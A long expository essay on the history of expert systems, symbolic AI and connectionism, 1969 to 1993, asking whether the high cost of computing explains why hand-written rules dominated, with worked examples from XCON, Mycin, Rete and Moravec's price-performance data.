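# Expert systems, symbolic AI and the cost of computing in the 1970s and 1980s

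## Symbolic AI, neural networks and the price of computing, 1969 to 1993

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules and reasons by manipulating them. It dominated AI research from the 1960s to the 1980s. Its main commercial product was the expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules, taken from human specialists, to a narrow task. The rival approach, connectionism, trains networks of simple neuron-like units by adjusting the strengths of their connections. Connectionists were prominent in the 1950s, had lost most of their standing in computer science by the 1970s, and slowly recovered it after 1986. Computers in those years were slow and expensive, and one common explanation for the dominance of hand-written rules is that researchers could not afford anything else. Other explanations include missing ideas, missing data, and the way sponsors gave out money.

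### A rule and a unit

The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used an expert system called XCON to turn customers' orders for its VAX computers into configurations that its factories could build. A made-up rule in the same style:

*If the order includes a second disk drive, and the first cabinet has no free space, then add another cabinet.*

Researchers call a statement of this form a production rule. The first release of XCON had 480 rules for configuring machines, and a part of the program called the inference engine decided which rules applied and chained them together. Somebody had to know each rule and write it down. The program mostly compared symbols and did very little arithmetic.

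A connectionist would supply examples in place of the rule. Take a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold, here 0.5. Otherwise it outputs 0. Suppose the right answer is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, and both weights start at 0.4. For the inputs (1, 0) the sum is 0.4, which falls short of the threshold, so the unit wrongly outputs 0. A learning procedure then corrects each weight:

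new wᵢ = old wᵢ + 0.2 × (correct output − actual output) × xᵢ

The error is 1, so w₁ rises to 0.6, while w₂ stays the same because its input was 0. The example (0, 1) raises w₂ to 0.6 in the same way, and from then on the unit gets all four possible inputs right. The two weights now hold the rule that either input is enough, although nobody wrote that rule down.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built the best-known early machine of this kind in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. His Mark I Perceptron had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to *Between the Booms*, an article by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM.

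### From *Perceptrons* to the end of the boom

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which showed that a network with a single layer of weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns. Extra layers remove these limits, but training them requires working out how much each weight in the middle contributed to an error, and the field had no standard method for that. Neural networks dropped out of the AI textbooks. Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences in her 1983 textbook.

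The first expert systems came from Stanford, where Edward Feigenbaum started the Heuristic Programming Project in the late 1960s. Dendral, which Feigenbaum developed with the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, inferred the structure of chemical compounds from their formulae and mass-spectrometer readings. Mycin, which followed in the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections.

Popular histories place a "first AI winter", a slump in money and confidence, in the 1970s. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates it to 1974–1980, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* says government funding dried up as the promises of the 1960s failed. Haigh disputes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computer scientists, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of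 1978, much faster than membership of the society as a whole. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in print through the 1970s. Haigh grants that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, attached more strings to its money after 1973, and that a few elite laboratories may have suffered for it. His evidence rules out a general collapse but not tighter budgets at individual laboratories, because a field can gain people while each project has less to spend.

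There is less disagreement about the 1980s. DEC put the savings from XCON and a related system at more than $40 million a year, and start-ups multiplied. Alarmed by Japan's Fifth Generation project, the United States, Britain and the European Community started large programmes of their own. DARPA began its programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, in 1983. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale warned an AI conference that inflated expectations could end in disaster, a prospect he said some colleagues called the "AI winter".

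"Learning representations by back-propagating errors", by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, appeared in *Nature* in 1986, midway through the boom, and revived connectionism. Backpropagation computes how much each connection in a layered network contributed to the error, so that a program can adjust all of them, including those in the middle.

The AI winter McDermott had predicted came roughly when he expected. According to Wikipedia's chronology, the market for Lisp machines (workstations built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI) collapsed in 1987, and Strategic Computing ended new spending on AI in 1988. DARPA had already dropped the programme's flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, at the end of 1987. The Fifth Generation project closed in the 1990s. Sources disagree about why the expert-system market failed. According to IEEE Spectrum, it depended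 on special hardware that could not compete with cheap desktop computers. Haigh, in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, blames the work of maintaining the systems. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, a level of upkeep that few companies could sustain.

### MIPS, FLOPs and price-performance

MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second. An instruction is an elementary step a processor takes, such as fetching a number from memory or comparing two symbols. One machine's instruction may do more work than another's, so a MIPS rating is only a rough guide. For example, Datapro's *DEC VAX-11 Systems* (1986), a buyer's guide, rated the VAX-11/780 at 1.06 MIPS, but Rich Alderson, an engineer who looked after vintage computers for a museum, recalled that DEC had aimed for 1 MIPS and missed by roughly half. The industry still used the machine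 as its standard for comparison. DEC's timeline describes its top models of 1987 as having up to 50 times the power of the "industry-standard VAX-11/780".

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part, and MFLOPS means millions of these operations per second. MFLOPS is the better unit for neural networks because training one consists largely of multiplying and adding such numbers. The most useful measurements come from the computer scientist Jack Dongarra, whose *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* (1993) compares machines ranging from home computers to supercomputers on a standard program that solves 100 equations in 100 unknowns. Solving n equations takes about 2n³/3 + 2n² operations, or about 687,000 for n = 100. An earlier edition, from Argonne National Laboratory, lists times of about five seconds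 for the VAX-11/780 and 0.056 seconds for a Cray-1S supercomputer.

The innermost step of that program replaces a number y with y + t·x, which takes one multiplication and one addition. The VAX took 14.4 microseconds per step, which is about 70,000 steps a second. The correction to a weight in the two-input unit has the same form, so Dongarra's test is a reasonable stand-in for training a network. It is a poor one for running an expert system, and Dongarra himself warned against judging a computer's overall performance by it.

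His figures are sustained speeds, meaning the speeds machines achieved on a real program. Manufacturers tend to quote the theoretical peak, which can be far higher. The Cray-1S had a peak of 160 MFLOPS but ran this test at 12 MFLOPS in 1983. Years later, the same hardware reached 27 MFLOPS with a better compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions.

Price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar buys. In *Power and Presence* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, plotted it for 150 computers and found that it doubled every two years up to 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s. Compute per project, the computing power one research project can use, did not grow at this rate. Moravec estimated that AI researchers worked on $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers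 in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. The money spent per machine fell about as fast as the price of computing, so the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS for some thirty years.

### What the machines cost

Moravec's prices are round numbers, and actual prices are harder to establish than speeds. The price of a VAX-11/780 depended on what the buyer got. Computer History Museum's *VAX 11/780 Computer* gives $120,000 to $160,000, while *DEC VAX 11*, a product report from early 1982, lists complete systems with disk and tape drives at $239,200 and $274,900. The PDP-10, DEC's large time-sharing computer and a mainstay of AI laboratories in the 1970s, is even harder to price. Bell, Kotok and colleagues, in *The Evolution of the DECsystem 10*, describe a family whose most expensive systems cost five times as much as its least expensive, so the table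 uses Moravec's figure for the decade. The dates of the PDP-10 processors come from DEC's *TOPS 10 20 Sales Training Student Guide*.

Lisp machines had a price advantage at first. Lisp ran slowly on expensive conventional computers, and the specialised machines were both faster and cheaper, according to the Computer History Museum's *LMI Lambda*. A press release in the museum's collection prices the smallest configuration of the Symbolics 3650 at $65,900. The 3650 belongs to a series that Symbolics introduced in 1983, according to the Canadian museum Ingenium, but it is probably a later model. The Centre for Computing History's *Symbolics 3620* describes a related machine, priced at $49,900, that came with manuals from the end of 1986.

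| Machine | Year | Price (dollars of the time) | Sustained speed (MFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-10 with KA10 processor | 1967 | about 1,000,000 (estimate from Moravec) | 0.040 at 32 bits |
| PDP-10 with KL10 processor | 1975 | about 1,000,000 (estimate from Moravec) | 0.27 at 32 bits |
| VAX-11/780 | 1978 | 239,200 to 274,900 (complete system, 1982) | 0.14; 0.25 at 32 bits |
| Cray-1S | 1983 (date of test) | no figure | 12 |
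| Symbolics 3650 | about 1986 (estimate) | 65,900 (smallest configuration) | no figure |
| Sun-4/260 workstation | about 1987 (estimate) | no figure | 1.1 |
| Gateway 2000 PC (66 MHz 486) | 1993 (date of report) | a few thousand (estimate from Moravec) | 2.4 |

All the speeds come from Dongarra and are for 64-bit arithmetic unless marked as 32-bit, which is less precise and usually faster. The VAX had an add-on that sped up floating-point work. The table has gaps because Dongarra recorded no prices and timed no Symbolics machine.

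On the 32-bit test, the KL10 ran at 0.27 MFLOPS and the VAX at 0.25, but the VAX cost perhaps a quarter as much. A laboratory that replaced a KL10 with a VAX saved a great deal of money, or could buy several VAXes and serve more people, but no single program ran any faster. This is an example of Moravec's flat line, and it would also explain how the membership Haigh describes could grow while individual projects were short of computing.

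In 1993 the Gateway was 17 times as fast as the VAX. If it cost around $3,000, a dollar bought more than a thousand times as much sustained arithmetic as it had on a complete VAX system, which is about what Moravec's doubling times imply for the years from 1978 to 1993. Access to computing also varied between groups. In 1983 the Cray ran Dongarra's test about 86 times as fast as a VAX, so a group with time on a Cray had a lead equal to nearly ten years of hardware progress at the pace of the 1980s.

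### The question as a counterfactual

Symbolic AI flourished while computing was expensive, and connectionism revived as computing became cheaper. The timing alone does little to prove that price caused the change, because ideas, data and budgets were changing over the same years. A more precise question is whether researchers would have chosen differently if a dollar had bought a thousand times as much computing in the 1970s and everything else about the field had been the same.

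Faster machines would have advanced neural networks sooner if compute was the obstacle, meaning that workable learning methods already existed but needed more operations than an ordinary project could afford. If the field lacked ideas, faster machines would have gone unused, or run programs with more rules, until researchers learned how to train networks of several layers. Data could also have been the bottleneck, because even a good method on a fast machine needs machine-readable examples, and there were few large collections of them before the Web. Funding is another possible constraint. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that AI's growth had depended largely on public money, with most of the federal share coming from DARPA and other defence bodies. A few sponsors with settled preferences could therefore have steered the field whatever computers cost.

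The four causes are hard to separate. Haigh writes that backpropagation needed vast amounts of both computer power and training data, which gives two of the causes equal weight. He also lists the reliance on large, expensive computers among the reasons why AI researchers were so exposed to the whims of government agencies. If so, cheap machines would have made researchers less dependent on those agencies as well as speeding up their calculations, and might have led to the ideas sooner by letting more people experiment. Read strictly, "everything else the same" excludes these side effects, but counting them makes the price of computing a larger part of the explanation.

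## How expert systems worked and why their builders put knowledge first

The people who built expert systems wrote knowledge into programs by hand because they believed that a program's performance depended mainly on the knowledge it contained about the task. They thought a faster machine or a more powerful inference engine would add much less. Their two best-known examples were Mycin, the Stanford program for infectious diseases, and XCON, which configured DEC's computers.

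### How Mycin reached a conclusion

Mycin's medical knowledge consisted of production rules, each with a number for how strongly the conclusion followed from the conditions. This is a simplified rule in the same style:

*If the organism is gram-positive, and it is round, and it grows in chains, then it is a streptococcus (0.6).*

(Gram-positive bacteria hold a purple dye in a standard laboratory test.) The number is a certainty factor, which runs from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

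The inference engine worked by backward chaining: it started from a hypothesis and looked for rules that could establish it. Suppose the hypothesis is that the organism is a streptococcus. The engine finds the rule above and makes its first condition, "gram-positive", the new goal. If another rule can establish that condition, the engine tries that rule next. If not, the program prompts the physician for the answer. If the answer is no, the engine drops the streptococcus rule without checking for chains and goes on to the next rule with the same conclusion. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session from June 1978 in which the physician types answers to a series of questions. The opening instructions allow for uncertain answers.

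Uncertain answers make a conclusion less certain. The engine multiplies the rule's own certainty, 0.6, by the lowest certainty among its three conditions. If the physician is sure of the first two conditions but gives the third a certainty of 0.8, the conclusion gets a certainty of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If all three conditions are certain, it gets the full 0.6.

Now suppose that a second rule, about the patient's infected heart valve, also points to a streptococcus, with a certainty of 0.5. The engine combines two positive factors a and b like this:

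combined certainty = a + b × (1 − a) = 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

The first rule leaves the total 0.4 short of certainty, and the second closes half of that gap. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total can never exceed 1. The formula treats the two rules as separate evidence, so if both rest on the same underlying fact, it counts that fact twice.

None of this needed much arithmetic. At the speed a VAX-11/780 reached on Dongarra's test, the calculations for several hundred rules would have taken about a hundredth of a second. The price of computing did not determine how Mycin handled evidence either. When its developers redesigned the part that chose drugs, they decided against Bayesian analysis, the standard way of combining probabilities, because they wanted judgements that physicians could supply and would find familiar.

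### Mycin against the specialists

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared the program with physicians on ten cases of meningitis. A physician who knew neither Mycin's methods nor its rules about meningitis chose varied and hard cases from the records of a county hospital. Five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student then prescribed drugs from written summaries of the cases, and the researchers ran Mycin on the same summaries. Including the treatment that the hospital's own physicians had given, each case had ten prescriptions. Eight outside specialists judged all 100 without knowing where each came from, or that a computer program had produced some of them.

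| Source of the prescriptions | Judged acceptable (out of 80 ratings) | Cases in which most judges accepted the prescription (out of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mycin | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Hospital's own physicians | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
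| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

Mycin came first, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on only ten cases. This suggests that it prescribed about as well as specialists and much better than a student. The judges also disagreed with each other. In one case Mycin prescribed penicillin; four of the eight judges would have given the same, and the other four rejected it because they wanted a second drug as well. Since the program worked from summaries, the test did not cover examining a patient and noticing what matters.

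Yu and colleagues attributed Mycin's success first to its knowledge, which for meningitis was more comprehensive than that of most physicians. The developers had drawn it from specialists, published series of cases and hundreds of records at three hospitals. The other reasons they gave were that the program was systematic, reflected the judgement of experienced clinicians and had up-to-date rules. They did not mention computing speed. The team, which included Mycin's developers, did not test this interpretation, for example by removing half the rules and rerunning the cases.

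### How XCON configured a computer

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott, who warned of an AI winter) began work on XCON in December 1978 and called it R1. It used forward chaining, which starts from the facts and applies whatever rules fit them until no more do. A working memory held the facts, which at first were just the items on the customer's order. In each cycle the engine found all the rules whose conditions held, picked one and carried out its action. The action changed the working memory, so different rules might apply in the next cycle. When several rules fit, the engine preferred one that matched all the facts another rule matched plus others, on the assumption that somebody had written it for that particular situation.

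One of the two sample rules in McDermott's *R1* (1980) connects a two-port disk drive to two controllers if the drive is unassigned and both controllers are of the right type and have nothing attached to them. A typical order had about 90 components. In a test on 50 orders, the program applied an average of 1,056 rules to each and took 2.5 minutes of processor time on a PDP-10 with a KL10 processor.

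Most of the computation in such a program goes into finding the rules that match. A simple engine would compare every condition of every rule with every fact, again on every cycle. XCON had 772 rules in June 1980, of which the 480 mentioned earlier were specific to configuration. Suppose each rule has five conditions and the working memory holds 200 facts. One cycle then takes 772 × 5 × 200 = 772,000 comparisons, and an order with 1,056 cycles takes about 815 million. At ten instructions per comparison, a 1 MIPS computer would need more than two hours to process the order.

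Charles Forgy, also at Carnegie Mellon, avoided most of this work with an algorithm he named Rete. A rule changes only a few facts when it fires, so nearly all the comparisons in one cycle repeat those of the cycle before, and Rete stores the results. It arranges the conditions of all the rules as a network of tests, in which rules with a condition in common share a test. Each test has a list of the facts that have passed it. The network also stores partial matches, which are sets of facts that satisfy some but not all of a rule's conditions. When a fact changes, the engine sends only that change through the network.

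The made-up rule from earlier adds a cabinet if the order includes a second disk drive and the first cabinet is full. The second drive is on the order from the start, so the network stores a match for that condition in the first cycle. Hundreds of cycles later, another rule fills the last space in the cabinet. The engine tests only this new fact and joins it to the stored match, so the cabinet rule can fire without another check of the order. If each firing changes two facts, the 772 rules need at most 7,720 comparisons per cycle, plus the work of joining partial matches, instead of 772,000.

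McDermott reported that each cycle took about 150 milliseconds on average, almost regardless of the number of rules or facts. That mattered a great deal to people who planned to keep adding rules, because each addition would have slowed a program with a simple engine. In exchange, Rete uses more memory. XCON filled 412 pages of memory, about four-fifths of what a PDP-10 program could normally address.

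Speed was still something of a problem. *The Formative Years*, McDermott's 1981 history of the project, reports that the average time per order had doubled to about five minutes by the summer of 1980, partly because orders had become more complex and partly because the program now ran incomplete orders twice. The project moved to a VAX-11/780 in August, and the time tripled to 15 minutes. The two machines were about equally fast on Dongarra's equations, so floating-point speed was a poor guide to how fast they would run a rule-based program, though the two versions of Lisp also differed. DEC wanted less than two minutes. Forgy rewrote the engine in BLISS, a language closer to the machine than Lisp, and timing studies suggested that an average order would then take 1.5 minutes on the same VAX. That is a tenfold gain from software alone, equal to about five years of hardware progress at the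 pace of the 1980s.

Even the slow version used little computing by the standards of a large company. XCON configured just over 500 orders in the first half of 1980. At 2.5 to 4 minutes each, 500 orders take about 21 to 33 hours of processor time.

### The knowledge principle

In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), Edward Feigenbaum concluded from Dendral and the programs that followed it that problem-solving power comes mainly from specialist knowledge, and that the method of inference is secondary. Earlier researchers had put their hopes in general methods, such as search, which improve with more computation and contain little knowledge of the task. Douglas Lenat and Feigenbaum later called Feigenbaum's conclusion the knowledge principle, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991). According to Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026), the slogan of the period was "in the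 knowledge lies the power".

The principle had some support from the fact that the programs' rules could be separated from their inference engines. Researchers at Stanford took the medical rules out of Mycin and were left with a working inference engine, EMYCIN, which could run rules on other subjects but could do nothing without any rules. Companies later sold empty engines like this as "shells". Senator writes that shells were not a viable business, because most of the cost of an expert system lay in acquiring the knowledge, and customers wanted a product that already contained it.

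XCON allows a rough estimate of how much computation knowledge could save. According to McDermott, an average of three rules could follow any given rule, and a complete configuration took about 800 steps. A program with no way to choose among the three would face 3⁸⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 382 digits. A computer a thousand times as fast could search about six steps further ahead in the same time. XCON's rules were specific enough that it almost never had to try alternatives. The exception was placing one kind of module, where the experts' knowledge did not always determine the sequence and the program had to search, taking perhaps 600 extra steps in a bad case.

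The calculation somewhat overstates the advantage of knowledge, since many of those sequences would lead to acceptable configurations and no sensible search program tries them all. But it explains why Feigenbaum and his colleagues were not waiting for cheaper machines. A thousandfold gain in computing power would extend the search by only six steps out of 800, so writing more rules was a much better use of their time.

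The argument leaves open where the knowledge should come from. It favours programs with a lot of knowledge over programs that search blindly, but it applies equally to knowledge learned from examples and to rules written by hand. In explaining why XCON's rules had become convoluted, McDermott mentioned in passing "our current ignorance of how to build programs that can learn". He, at least, wrote rules by hand partly because he knew of no good alternative, which supports missing ideas as an explanation.

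John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, also thought that computing power was not the obstacle. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that McCarthy, his adviser, argued in many essays that existing computers were sufficient for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Neither his view nor Feigenbaum's, that programs lacked knowledge, gives much reason to expect that cheap computers would have changed the course of the field.

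Moravec rejected McCarthy's view, which he describes as the orthodoxy of the early 1970s. He was working on computer vision, and it was obvious to him that the laboratory's PDP-10 was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. He estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 10¹² operations a second, a million times what AI researchers had. He is therefore reporting an opponent's opinion some thirty years later, though he says McCarthy published it.

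The two men may each have been right about his own kind of work. A camera produces a stream of numbers that a program must process many times a second, while a customer's order is a short list of symbols that can wait a few minutes. XCON's success shows that the computers of 1980 were good enough for the second kind of task. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because the people who built expert systems picked problems that suited the method. McDermott nearly started with a less suitable problem, DEC's PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components as the VAX and looser constraints on how they fitted together. He believed that if he had, DEC would probably never have adopted XCON.

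### Getting the knowledge out of experts

Knowledge engineering is the work of drawing knowledge out of specialists and writing it as rules. Its slowness became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. McDermott recorded this work unusually well. He spent several days at DEC learning the basics, took home two manuals, and in about three person-months wrote a prototype with some 250 rules that could configure simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

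McDermott could not get these extra rules from interviews alone. He found that experts could supply much of what they knew only when they saw the program make a mistake. He would show them a configuration, they would object to something in it, and discussing that fault would yield several new rules. The experts wrongly swore that they had told him everything about two parts of the task, and he wrote those parts as ordinary Lisp code. Collecting eight to ten facts on each of 420 components took another three person-months, because DEC had no single source for them and much of the information was not machine-readable.

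In late 1979 six experts checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, nearly all at a level of detail that the people who normally did the job never went into. DEC put the program to work in January 1980 and expected that it would soon get at least 90% of orders right. From May to the end of the year, staff at the plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. About a fifth of the reports were false alarms, and another fifth came from errors in the data people had typed in. If each report concerned one fault, roughly a quarter of all orders had a real fault caused by the program's rules or its list of components. McDermott attributed these faults to the program's knowledge still being very incomplete, because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

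The pace of this process depended on people, so a faster computer would have done little to speed it up. Experts had to read configurations, and during the first months of regular use McDermott fixed the rules on monthly visits to DEC. Programs that induced rules from examples offered a way to avoid the interviews, and some of them ran on the same machines.

*AI memories*, a memoir by an analyst who followed the industry in the 1980s, raises a more basic objection, which is that the method assumed somebody already knew the necessary rules. In fields such as marketing, the useful patterns lay in large collections of data that no expert had absorbed, so a knowledge engineer had nothing to extract. The analyst thinks this is why marketing saw so few expert systems.

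### Brittleness and Cyc

Expert systems were also brittle, meaning that they worked well within their subject and failed badly just outside it. One reason, according to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik's *Expert Systems* (1986), is that programs such as Mycin focused on a single task and relied on ready-made tactics more than on first principles, and their rules often did not specify the limits of the knowledge they contained. A program with rules only for infections will go on matching them against a patient who has something else, whereas a physician who meets an unfamiliar disease can usually tell that something does not fit.

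Lenat and Feigenbaum believed the solution was more knowledge. A specialist whose expertise runs out falls back on common sense and on analogies with other subjects, and they argued that a program would need the same broad foundation. Lenat had started to build one in 1984 with a project called Cyc, which employed people to write down in formal logic the common knowledge that encyclopedias leave out. The plan was to add knowledge by hand until Cyc could understand ordinary text, after which it would acquire most of its further knowledge by reading.

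No other project tested the knowledge principle on a scale close to Cyc's. In 1995 Lenat reported that Cyc had taken about 100 person-years of work and contained roughly 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written statements about them. That is 10,000 statements per person-year, or 40 per working day. The work continued for decades at Cycorp, and by Lenat's death in 2023 the total effort was many times larger. Cyc found some paying users, but the hoped-for switch from writing statements by hand to having Cyc learn by reading did not happen close to the original schedule, and other AI programs did not come to rely on Cyc for their common sense.

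Senator judges Cyc more favorably than most and calls it perhaps the most significant good result of the expert-system years. He also describes today's large language models as another way of capturing knowledge, which they take from internet text without anyone entering it by hand. If that is right, Lenat was correct that programs need an enormous amount of everyday knowledge but wrong to think that people could write it all down. It is less clear that he could have avoided this mistake in 1984, because the alternative needed far more computing and machine-readable text than anyone then had.

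### Upkeep and survival

When DEC took XCON over from Carnegie Mellon, it planned to have a group of 12 people maintain the system, five of them working on the rules. Stephen Polit, a DEC engineer, recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that the group needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before it could do this alone. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system. To avoid the same trouble with later systems, DEC set up a training programme with 14 weeks of classes and a nine-month apprenticeship.

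XCON had about 2,500 rules when Polit described it in the mid-1980s, and 6,200 a few years later. By then about half the rules changed every year, or about 60 a week, because DEC kept bringing out new products. The program still performed well but was getting harder to modify, so DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, to make the next version easier to maintain.

McDermott had written that adding a rule to XCON was straightforward, because each rule specified the situations in which it applied. But an engineer who helped move the program into DEC recalls, in a reader's comment under *AI memories*, that new rules often sent it into an endless loop, and that finding the cause took hours because the debugging tools were poor. The developers eventually added a counter that forced rules to run in a fixed order, which defeated much of the purpose of letting the engine choose which rule to run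 next. This is one man's recollection from long afterwards, but it fits DEC's later difficulties better than McDermott's early optimism does.

DEC could afford the upkeep. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported savings of $25 million a year from XCON alone, while DEC's 59 maintenance staff in 1989 would have cost about $6 million a year at $100,000 each. A firm with a smaller problem would have had much smaller savings to cover the cost of maintenance.

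Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, took a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems, traced an important subset by telephone and collected details on each. Most had fallen into disuse between 1987 and 1992, and about a third were still thriving. Systems usually failed because users had never accepted them, the developers had left, the handover from development to maintenance had gone badly, or the company's priorities had changed. Poor technical performance and poor economic return were generally not the cause.

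None of those causes has much to do with the price of computers. Two of them, the loss of developers and the difficult handover, are related to writing knowledge by hand, since a large collection of rules is hard to change for anyone who did not help write it. The method is partly to blame for these two problems, which Gill classes as managerial, because it depends so heavily on keeping particular people.

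*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* reported more favorable results, with published records of 440 systems in use, some of which had cut the time for a task from days to minutes. The survey does not contradict Gill, because people are more likely to publish accounts of systems that work, and a record from 1988 does not show that the system was still running in 1993. Both counts may also miss some surviving systems. Senator points out that rule-based processing became a standard feature of Oracle and other database software, and people in the industry told Phillips, for *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999), that they stopped calling a program artificial intelligence once it was successful.

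## The case that expensive computing decided the outcome

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton writes that if computation were constant, building human knowledge into programs would be "one of the only ways to improve performance". Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error), means this as a criticism, because the price of computation falls exponentially and massively more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Researchers who build in what they know make quick gains and then get stuck, while general methods such as search and learning keep improving.

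Whether the criticism is fair to the AI researchers of the 1970s depends on how much of the cheaper computation reached them. Moravec says that almost none did for thirty years. If he is right, the builders of expert systems had a roughly fixed amount of computation, and Sutton concedes that in that case using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. The view that expensive computing decided the outcome is most persuasive in this form, because it doesn't require anybody to have been foolish. Hand-written rules were still not inevitable, since a better algorithm also gets more out of a fixed machine, as Forgy's Rete did.

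*Large Language Models* (2023), by the theoretical physicist Michael Douglas, adds the shortage of data to the argument. Douglas writes that when computing power and data are both limited, building human understanding directly into a system is a significant advantage. When both are plentiful, the advantage disappears and may become a handicap, because human effort becomes the scarce resource. Geoffrey Hinton also lists small datasets alongside slow computers among the things that held neural networks back. On this account, cheaper computers alone would not have been enough, because a laboratory with a thousand times the power but few examples to learn from would still have had a good reason to write rules.

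### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

The evidence that computing power stood still is a list of the machines AI researchers used, which Moravec (1998) gives in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | among the most expensive of its day | "a good fraction of a MIPS" |
| 1960s | DEC PDP-1 and PDP-6 | a few million dollars | "a good fraction of a MIPS" |
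| 1970s | DEC PDP-10 | about $1,000,000 | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | DEC VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

The PDP-10's price comes from Moravec's book. He estimates that computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990. After 1990 the machines in AI laboratories could not get much cheaper, so they got faster instead, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

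In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec attributes AI laboratories' limited computing power to a lack of money. The first reasoning and translation programs disappointed their sponsors, who then paid for medium-sized machines instead of the largest ones. Military support fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and laboratories kept their PDP-10s for most of the 1970s. Stanford got a faster model, rated at 1.5 MIPS, because DEC donated it. Funding improved a little in the early 1980s, but more groups were sharing it. Weapons laboratories, by contrast, repeatedly bought new supercomputers.

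The computing power available to AI researchers probably rose more than Moravec's chart shows. His doubling times imply that a dollar bought about 7,000 times as much computing in 1988 as in 1965. In his book, the price of a typical AI machine falls by a factor of only 1,000 over roughly the same years, which implies a sevenfold rise in power. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), an essay he wrote as a student at Stanford, Moravec estimated that each user of a shared PDP-10 got about a tenth of its power. Someone who moved from a shared PDP-10 to their own Sun-3 therefore had perhaps ten times as much computing, though his chart shows no change in that period. But gains of seven or ten times are tiny next to 7,000, so they don't undermine his main claim that most of the fall in prices went into more and cheaper machines, and very little into larger programs.

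This explains the choice of method only if the best method depends on computing power, as Moravec thinks it does. In computer vision, he writes, the best programs at 1 MIPS were hand-crafted for efficiency. Programs at 100 MIPS compared many hypotheses and had so many adjustable numbers that a learning procedure set them better than an overworked programmer could. His clearest example is reading printed text, because the task stayed the same while the method changed. At the end of the 1980s, good programs on 10 MIPS computers used hand-designed detectors for parts of letters and learned very little. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything from data. Moravec names no programs here and gives no error rates. Backpropagation had also come back into use shortly before this change, so faster machines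 may be only part of the reason for it.

Moravec did not expect more computing power to favour neural networks. In 1998 he told a critic that more specialised ways of organising control and learning seemed much better for robots. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview, reports that he had imagined advanced AI as a set of human-coded modules and was surprised by networks that develop their abilities from data. If even the leading advocate of computing power thought this, researchers in the 1970s might not have used a thousandfold increase in computing power for connectionism.

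### Two days for one image

Moravec was already making this argument in his 1976 essay, while computing power was still scarce. He complained that slow machines forced researchers "to expend our human resources" on finding answers that needed less computation, even where there was no evidence that such answers existed. His example was vision, where one simple operation, such as subtracting the local average from every point, took a PDP-10 at least 10 seconds on a picture of 256 by 256 points and would take 160 seconds on a picture of a million points. He estimated that human vision performs 10,000 of these million-point operations every second, which makes it 1.6 million times as fast as the PDP-10.

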